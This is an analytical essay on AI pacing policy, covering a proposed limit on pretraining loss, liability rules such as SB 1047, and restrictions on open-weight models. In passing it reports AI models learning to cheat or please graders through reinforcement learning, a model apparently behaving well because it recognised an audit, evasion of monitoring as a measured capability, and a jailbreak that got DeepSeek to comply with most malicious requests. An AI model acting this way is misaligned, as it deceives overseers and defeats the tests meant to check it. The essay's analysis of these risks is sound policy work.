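Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but his first objection to the proposed limit is that a model can improve enormously while its pretraining loss stays the same. 机器之心 reproduces the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

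| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but smaller distortions would also work. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 learns to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in ten billion. Each of those tokens has a loss of 23, so the average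 rises to 0.92.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists less obvious methods, such as changing how training winds down or training the model on a different objective. A developer would lose almost nothing by using them, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a finished model look weaker is harder, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Even honest laboratories would need to agree on how to calculate loss. If a passage has a total loss of 90, a model that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and the OpenAI employees said the adjustment wasn't difficult.

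Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train suspect models further to bring out any hidden abilities. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company has other reasons to change its training objective. A laboratory that inflates its loss escapes the limit, but the limit backfires only if it leads laboratories to do something more dangerous than they would have done without it.

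### Whether laboratories would turn to riskier training

Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss might increase risk. If laboratories couldn't improve pretraining, they would use smaller, cheaper base models and give them much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

The incentive is plausible because reinforcement learning already works well. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would not affect. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared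 with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If leading laboratories are similar, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller once they moved their researchers and chips to the unrestricted stage.

However, OpenAI moved to reinforcement learning without any limit on pretraining, and laboratories will keep expanding it with or without one. Only the extra reinforcement learning that the limit caused would count towards a backfire.

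Kaplan's evidence that this would be dangerous comes partly from four Claude models that went through later training at around the same time. The larger and better the pretrained model, the lower its score for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit. 机器之心 gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it was being audited. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of more reinforcement learning, because the models differed mainly in the pretrained model they were built on. It supports the idea that stopping pretraining would forgo a safety benefit, but it covers only four models and the differences between them are small.

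He also argues that reinforcement learning magnifies grading mistakes. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. If one of them accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training makes the model better at cheating. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Correct grading might not remove the danger entirely, because a model could still learn a general habit of pleasing its grader. To use invented figures, suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 successful attempts. Training would reinforce the tricks specific to each kind of task 100 times if there were ten kinds, but only once if there were 1,000. Working out what the grader will reward can help with every task, so training might reinforce that habit 1,000 times in either case. The habit therefore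 gains an advantage over the narrower tricks as the tasks become more varied.

A lab that had to rely on reinforcement learning for general ability would probably want to train on a wide variety of tasks, so this reasoning fits Kaplan's worry. But it doesn't show that real models learn to chase reward, and useful habits such as checking their work could spread the same way.

Pachocki accepts part of the argument. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that a model with generally "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them to reach its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. But he worries about stronger pretraining because it lets models do more without written reasoning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledged the problem and replied that the models developers use as monitors can improve along with pretraining. He concluded that restricting only pretraining would be the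 greater risk.

Nobody has compared the two dangers directly. Researchers could do so by training a weaker base model with heavy reinforcement learning and a stronger one with less until both were equally capable, then measuring how often each cheated and how easily a monitor caught the cheating. For now, Kaplan's claim rests on preliminary evidence and on arguments about how training works, which isn't enough to show that a limit on loss would leave people in more danger than no limit.

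### Unused algorithms

A limit could also cause unused progress to build up. Laboratories would still have a reason to find better pretraining methods, even if they couldn't use them in a large model yet. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Safety researchers would then face a sudden jump in ability instead of several smaller ones.

Larsen and colleagues take this seriously but still favour the proposal. A later jump does net harm only if its harm outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and it might never come if the limits last or governments relax them slowly. They also think it plausible that current base models are good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They treat that as a reason to add other restrictions, since a first standard could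 be improved. They would change their minds if work on a loss limit crowded out something better, though they think this unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Because the capability tests come after reinforcement learning, laboratories couldn't avoid them by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

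Companies could still run the tests badly. Kaplan's point that they won't make their products look weak is less reassuring for a model that only their own staff use, because a poor published score wouldn't lose them customers. A company could test such a model carelessly and keep using it at full strength. Kaplan's plan also relies on outside evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting them in, according to 机器之心.

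Kaplan also supports a delay of some days between finishing a new model and using it for AI research, to leave time for testing. The delay would apply no matter how the developer had trained the model, so it gives developers no reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

### Whether publishing the figures intensifies the race

Any common limit would require laboratories to share figures they normally keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which knowing more about rivals can make everyone less safe.

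Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

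Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower lets the leader win only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

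If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 percent. Close races are the most dangerous because the leader would risk losing by being more careful.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety of μ/(2e). If each knows only its own, it chooses c/(1 + e). Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

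| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In all three cases here, the teams are safest when they know nothing. But AI laboratories already know their own results, so publishing them would move the laboratories from the middle column to the last one. That makes no difference to the risk in the first case, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. Publication can reduce risk because a team that sees it has a large lead can take more precautions, but it can also increase risk because two teams may discover they are almost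 level.

Later formal work also found that the answer depends on the kind of race. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled developers who can follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster. When someone could win quickly, developers who ignored safety tended to win at society's expense, which gave regulators a reason to act. In a long race, society did better under some conditions if developers took more risks. The researchers warned that applying the same rules in every case might not have the intended effect.

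The race doesn't seem to have sped up after OpenAI published its figures. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Nothing links that decision to OpenAI's figures, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge their effect. The figures also gave rivals only a partial view. For example, Anthropic had no capability score for OpenAI's strongest unreleased model.

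Companies could publish evidence of restraint as well as capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In one illustration, the share for research that makes models more capable falls from 64 to 19 percent. Rivals could then trust a company that said it was slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues' game leaves out this benefit because its teams can't make verifiable promises.

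A more radical idea is to require any laboratory that begins using a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Laboratories automate AI research partly because a better internal model gives them a head start on the next one. If rivals could use the same model, that advantage would shrink, and each laboratory would have a reason to let others pay for developing new models.

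In the racing game, sharing narrows the leader's lead, which makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes losing less bad, which reduces e. Suppose the lead starts at 0.2 and e at 1, so the leader's safety is 0.2. If sharing halves the lead, safety rises to 0.4 if e falls to 0.25, but drops to 0.125 if e falls only to 0.8.

The case for sharing also depends on companies honestly providing their best models at a reasonable price, which regulators would find hard to check. Coding models earn so much money that laboratories would still want to build them. In the short term, sharing would probably speed up AI development overall, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again.

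## Liability and the move to other places or weaker firms

Unlike a limit on training, liability applies after a model has hurt someone, when a court makes the developer pay for the harm. Supporters expect developers to be more careful because they might have to pay. Opponents of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, predicted that developers would instead leave the state or keep their products out of it. A developer could also hand risky work to a company too small to pay for an accident. Evidence from other industries suggests that this last response is the most dangerous of the three, though a well-written law can do a lot to prevent it.

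### What SB 1047 would have made developers pay for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers weren't responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

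If a developer broke the rules, the Attorney General could sue it for damages, including punitive damages. If the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30 percent for later violations. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the penalty could reach about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Damages for a critical harm could be many times larger.

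The bill left existing law in place, so victims could still bring their own lawsuits. It also required courts to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated and documented its risks when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Carmakers had feared that juries would treat such documents as evidence of guilt.

Two clauses dealt with companies that might try to avoid paying. One voided any contract that shifted the developer's liability to its customers. The other let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if a company had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to limit its liability and this would frustrate recovery.

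### Who said companies would leave

In a letter to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities elsewhere. OpenAI was not announcing that it would move. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

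Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the state's AI bill might lead companies to incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Mozilla and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The Democrats also objected that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still in their infancy.

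Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody had to act on these warnings. The response to SB 53 doesn't test them either, because that law doesn't make developers pay for the harm their models cause. OpenAI also warned in 2023 that it might have to leave Europe over the AI Act, but it stayed.

OpenAI has since lobbied to change liability law, which costs much less than moving a laboratory to escape it. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue over disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech News Day's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To be protected, a developer would have to show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless could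 therefore avoid paying damages.

### What each response would save

SB 1047 defined a developer by the model it trained, regardless of where its offices were. A company that moved its researchers to Texas but kept selling to Californians would still have violated the bill if it released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Similarly, under ordinary accident law, a state's courts can generally hear a claim against a company that sells its product in the state and injures someone there, even if its engineers work elsewhere.

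Moving might help a company avoid duties that apply to training itself. California's SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol before training began, but the state would have had a weaker claim to control work done entirely in another state. A company might also try to move its money where courts can't reach it, but if it has many customers in California, a court can seize its income there.

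Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion a year in one state (all figures here are invented). Each year, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident in that state that would do $10 billion of damage, so the developer would pay an average of $100 million a year. Safety work costing $30 million would halve the chance of an accident. The developer could also use a contractor that has only $500 million and costs an extra $10 million. The contractor is less careful, so the chance of an accident would rise to 1.5 percent.

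| Response | Cost of the response | Expected damages paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and do no extra safety work | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Stay and do the safety work | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| Move the laboratory, do the safety work and keep selling | $230 million | $50 million | $280 million |
| Stop selling in the state | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion |
| Use the contractor | $10 million | $7.5 million | $17.5 million |

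A developer can reduce the damages it owes by leaving the market, but not by moving its laboratory. Leaving makes sense only if the product earns less there than the developer would spend on safety and damages. If the model earned $60 million a year in the state, for example, the developer would withdraw it rather than spend $80 million. Free or experimental products are therefore the most likely to be withdrawn.

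The contractor is by far the cheapest choice because it can't pay more than it has, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Without the liability rule, the developer would have skipped the safety work, and the chance of an accident would have been 1 percent. The rule raises it to 1.5 percent. If the contractor were as careful as the developer would have been without the rule, the chance would have stayed at 1 percent.

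The result changes if courts can make the developer pay what the contractor can't. Let q be the probability that they do. Using the contractor then costs $17.5 million plus $142.5 million × q. When q is above about 44 percent, this is more than $80 million, and the developer does better to keep the work and do it carefully.

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, works through a similar example and finds that higher damages can make contractors less attractive, because a careless contractor then becomes a bigger danger to the company that hires it. When the damage from an accident doubles, the probability at which the company brings the work in-house falls from 70 to 57 percent.

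Even a large developer can be too small to pay for a catastrophe. A company that must pay for any accident chooses its spending on safety, e, to minimise:

e + p(e) × D

Here p(e) is the chance of an accident at spending level e, and D is the damage. If the company's assets, A, are smaller than D, it minimises e + p(e) × A instead. A developer worth $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion of damage has only a tenth of the financial incentive to prevent it, so liability alone is weakest for the kind of disaster SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent.

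### Products withheld from Europe

Lofgren's example of a withheld product was Meta's multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text), which the company decided in 2024 not to release in the European Union. That decision came from a dispute over whether EU data-protection law allowed Meta to train its models on what Europeans had posted on its services.

Other well-known delays had similar causes. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot for about a month in 2023, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features in the EU until the following spring, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products.

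These cases show that companies will withhold an AI product from a large market, at least for a while, but none was a response to liability for accidents. A regulator can order a company to stop using data or change a product, and the company can avoid breaking the law by waiting until the rules are clear. Waiting helps less with liability, because the product could still cause an accident whenever it goes on sale. A delay raises risk only if customers turn to a less careful supplier in the meantime.

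### Factories that moved abroad

The best measurements of companies moving abroad come from air-pollution rules. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required polluting factories in counties with dirty air to install expensive equipment, while those in cleaner counties faced much lighter rules. Counties moved in and out of the strict category, so Hanna could compare companies in the same industry and follow each company as the rules for its factories changed.

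The strict rules led these companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. Hanna's 2006 working paper, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, explains the first figure. On average, about 6 percent of a company's American factories in an industry faced the strict rules. Each percentage point added $329,000, or about 0.9 percent, to its foreign assets in that industry, so 6 points added a little over 5 percent. The total increase equaled about 0.6 percent of the assets that multinationals held at home in polluting industries. The full effect of regulation may have been larger, because some companies could have moved production to a cleaner American county instead of abroad.

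The companies didn't shift their foreign investment toward the places with the weakest rules. The share going to poorer countries stayed about the same, and the companies mostly expanded existing foreign operations rather than entering new countries. Hanna measured investment and output, so the study doesn't show whether the foreign factories polluted more than the American ones would have.

The comparison with AI works only for rules that apply based on where a company does its work. A factory in Canada could avoid the American equipment rules and sell its goods in the United States, but a developer in Canada whose model harmed Americans could still face an American lawsuit. Hanna's results are therefore a better guide to rules on training, such as SB 1047's safety protocol, than to liability for accidents.

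### Companies too small to pay

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Inspectors later found Kepone dust covering the factory floor, and both companies had been illegally discharging the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth only $32, as Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

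To look for a pattern beyond one scandal, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the number of small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Their paper, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, focused on dangers such as substances that cause disease years after a worker is exposed. The delay gives a company time to put the dangerous work in a separate firm, which may have no money left when people sue. They linked the growth of small firms in risky industries to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

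They concluded that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20 percent, a figure Brooks quotes from their paper. This very large estimate rests on counts of new firms, which don't show which companies gave up dangerous work or whether more workers became ill. The study is therefore better evidence that companies changed their behaviour than that risk rose.

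The economists Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, while the number of states with strict liability, which makes even careful polluters pay, rose from 27 to 40. They had previously found that states with strict liability had more spills than similar states and continued to have more after adopting the rule, so the rule appeared to have backfired.

But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After accounting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe, though they also found signs that small firms were taking on riskier work because they had less to lose. According to another summary of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, strict liability also made spills less frequent, and the number of small firms hadn't necessarily grown. If these results are right, some dangerous work shifted to weaker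 firms, but the benefits of liability were larger. This conclusion depends on how well the researchers modelled each state's choice of law, since simpler methods didn't show the benefit.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

The closest match to the warnings about SB 1047 comes from oil shipping. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased liability for spills and let states impose even more. Brooks counts 23 coastal states with their own spill laws, including 20 states that set no limit on liability. Industry groups warned that responsible shippers would abandon American waters to poorly maintained ships whose owners couldn't pay, and that spills would increase.

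Some companies did try to protect themselves. Exxon moved its shipping to a subsidiary called Sea-River, though it denied doing so to avoid liability, and Texaco removed its name from its 31 tankers. One entrepreneur offered to take on refiners' liability by buying their oil while it was at sea, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel. Shell, Elf Aquitaine and several tanker companies announced they would stop sailing to the United States.

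Shell and Elf continued to charter ships to American ports. A government-commissioned study of 25 leading independent tanker companies found almost no change in how much they traded there. The American route was the largest in the world, and shipping costs rose only slightly at first.

The big oil companies also began to carry more of their own oil. Their share of crude shipped by water within the United States had been between 27 and 29 percent every year from 1982 to 1989. It jumped to 62 percent in 1990 and never fell below that level before the data ended in 1996. In the United Kingdom, where the law hadn't changed, the big companies' shipments rose by 12 percent in 1990 and fell back the next year.

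Brooks explains that the oil companies could not be sure of escaping liability by hiring someone else to ship their oil. Some states made both the owner of the oil and the owner of the ship pay for a spill. Courts could hold a company responsible for a contractor it controlled, and a spill would damage the oil company's reputation whoever owned the ship. Because the oil companies might have to pay anyway, they had good reason to choose their own crews.

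The timing is a reason for some caution, because the big companies' share of shipments more than doubled in a single year, while their share of American tanker capacity hardly changed until 1993. They could have taken over running ships faster than they bought them, but some of the jump might also come from a change in who officially operated each ship. *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, a dissertation at George Washington University, supports Brooks with a different comparison, finding that tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to visit ports where the owner of the oil was also liable.

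Tankers and barges also spilled less, averaging about 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988 and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Liability doesn't account for the whole drop, because the same act required double hulls, the number of spills was already falling, and ships carried less domestic crude. But the increase in spills that the industry had predicted didn't happen.

Oil shipping may differ from the industries that Ringleb and Wiggins studied because people notice a large spill at once and can usually find out whose oil it was. A worker who develops cancer 20 years later may not know which employer was responsible, or may find that it no longer exists. The attack on Hugging Face was as easy to trace as an oil spill, and some other AI accidents would be too. But it could be much harder to prove that a particular model had helped someone make a weapon. SB 1047 addressed this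 by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make harm traceable to their models.

### Making sure that someone can pay

SB 1047's clause on corporate structures would have worked best against a developer that put a dangerous model in its own subsidiary. The clause applied only to affiliated companies, so it might not have covered an independent contractor like Life Sciences. The bill's ban on shifting liability to customers might not have covered such a contractor either.

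In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a broader model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. People could sue them directly, including in class actions, for up to six years after discovering an injury. The bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and companies that deploy the model could all be liable for the same harm. A victim could recover the money from whichever of them could pay, so a developer would save much less by hiring a contractor with little money.

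The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description seems to cover agents that break into another company's systems during a test, but it is less clear that it would cover a model that did what a criminal asked. Because the rule would be federal, a developer couldn't avoid it by moving from California to Texas.

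These rules make more companies responsible, but they don't guarantee that any of them has enough money to pay damages. A government can require companies to have a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they do dangerous work. In the example, a contractor that needed $10 billion of cover would pay for the whole risk through its premiums and lose its price advantage. Insurance can also reward safety. The associations that insure nearly all tanker owners base their premiums on the owner's reputation and the ship's type and age. AI insurers would have far fewer past accidents to guide them, so they might charge careful and careless developers much the same.

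Tanker owners already had to prove they could pay for a spill, and the 1990 act raised the minimum from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's registered size. Insurers threatened not to cover ships on American routes, but independent owners still met the requirement. Many first postponed it by changing a ship's operator before the old limits expired in 1994, which let the ship keep those limits for another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month for new certificates, but it received 615 in December 1994.

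How useful a minimum is also depends on the amount. A tanker of 100,000 registered tons had to show that it could pay $120 million, while Exxon agreed to spend about $2 billion to restore the environment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Setting the minimum for AI developers high enough to cover a catastrophe could drive out small companies that pose little danger, and insurers might refuse to offer that much insurance. Brooks adds that a fully insured company has less reason to be careful.

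## Restrictions on open-weight models

Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to a developer, which is hard when anyone can download a model, modify it and give it a new name. Some people therefore want to stop developers from publishing the weights (trained parameters) of dangerous models. In one of the 2023 LessWrong stories, banning open-weight models sends customers to the biggest developers. Today those customers could also switch to Chinese open-weight models. If the Chinese models are more dangerous, a ban on domestic ones could increase risk.

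No country appears to have tried such a ban. The United States and China have adopted or proposed narrower restrictions, and American politicians mostly want to limit Chinese open-weight models while encouraging domestic ones.

### Current and proposed restrictions

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general American ban on Chinese open-weight models as of October 2026. The government was excluding them from some public purchases and supporting American competitors, while companies such as Anthropic were making their own models' abilities harder for rivals to copy.

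On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Their 12 recommendations, none of which is law, also include an American open-weight initiative, regular government evaluations of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

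China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, key information infrastructure or core government work.

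The draft also covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

Public comment on China's draft export controls on AI technology closed on 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Since the day the draft came out, companies have had to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

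Under the Chinese draft, publishing a model built on one of the banned technologies might count as an illegal export, so the draft comes closer to limiting domestic release than anything proposed in Washington. But most Chinese open-weight models probably wouldn't fall into the banned categories. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

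### How a domestic ban could backfire

Suppose domestic models account for 60 percent of a country's use of open-weight models, and foreign ones account for 40 percent. A given amount of use does 1 unit of harm with a domestic model and 3 units with a foreign one. All of these numbers are invented. The average harm is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

The government then bans domestic open-weight models. Some of their users move to foreign ones. The rest switch to a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and which does 0.5 units of harm. If s is the share that moves to foreign models, the average becomes:

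0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × [3s + 0.5 × (1 − s)] = 1.5 + 1.5s

The average falls from 1.8 to 1.5 if none of the displaced users switch to foreign models, and rises to 3 if all of them do. The ban backfires if more than 20 percent of them switch, because the average then exceeds its old level.

With d, f and c for the harm done by domestic, foreign and closed models, the break-even share is:

s* = (d − c) / (f − c)

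Whether the ban raises or lowers the average danger depends entirely on how dangerous the three kinds of model are, not on their original market shares. People who already use foreign models keep using them, so they affect the average but not the direction in which the ban moves it.

| Harm from domestic model | Harm from foreign model | Harm from closed model | Ban backfires if more than this share moves to foreign models |
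|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 31 percent |

The most important assumption is that foreign models are more dangerous than domestic ones. If they are equally dangerous and the closed model is safer, the ban can't increase risk this way, even if every user switches to a foreign model.

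The formula also treats everyone who switches as equally likely to do harm. Suppose attackers cause half of the harm, and 90 percent of them switch to foreign models but only 5 percent of other users do. Those who switch were causing 47.5 percent of the harm, well above the 20 percent limit. Because few ordinary customers switch, a survey of businesses could miss most of the effect.

### How many users would move

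Chinese models are already the most popular open-weight models by several measures. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, with over 100,000 derivatives. Seven of the ten most downloaded models there in November and December 2025 came from Chinese labs, according to a summary of the paper on longform.social. Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* in The News.

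Counts of downloads and derivatives don't measure market share, because a company can download a model once and use it millions of times, or download it repeatedly and never put it into a product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track. Its investigation with Moolenaar's committee looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley reports that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

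These figures are still useful for estimating s, because they suggest that many customers find Chinese models good enough. American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to customise. On platforms such as OpenRouter, they cost up to 17 times less than comparable American models, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

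A company that runs an American open-weight model on its own computers probably values low cost and control. Switching to a Chinese open-weight model would preserve both, whereas a closed model would usually cost more and give the company less control. Some firms would still choose the closed model, especially if they feared losing government contracts, but more than a fifth could easily choose the Chinese one.

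Experience with Chinese telecoms equipment suggests that buyers may put price ahead of security concerns. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that he expects companies and utilities to make the same choice with AI.

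In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Data on what those customers used next would show how readily people move to Chinese models when an American one disappears. The data would be an imperfect guide to the effects of a ban on open-weight models, because people who pay for the best closed models probably care less about price than users of open-weight models do.

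China could also make switching to Chinese models harder. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Fewer users would switch if the best Chinese models were unavailable or expensive, but users could still turn to the models Chinese labs have already published.

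### Whether Chinese models are more dangerous

The clearest government comparison dates from September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the center used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

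Most of the American models in the evaluation were closed, so this very large gap is better evidence of a difference between open and closed models than of one between Chinese and American open-weight models. DeepSeek has also replaced the models that the centre tested.

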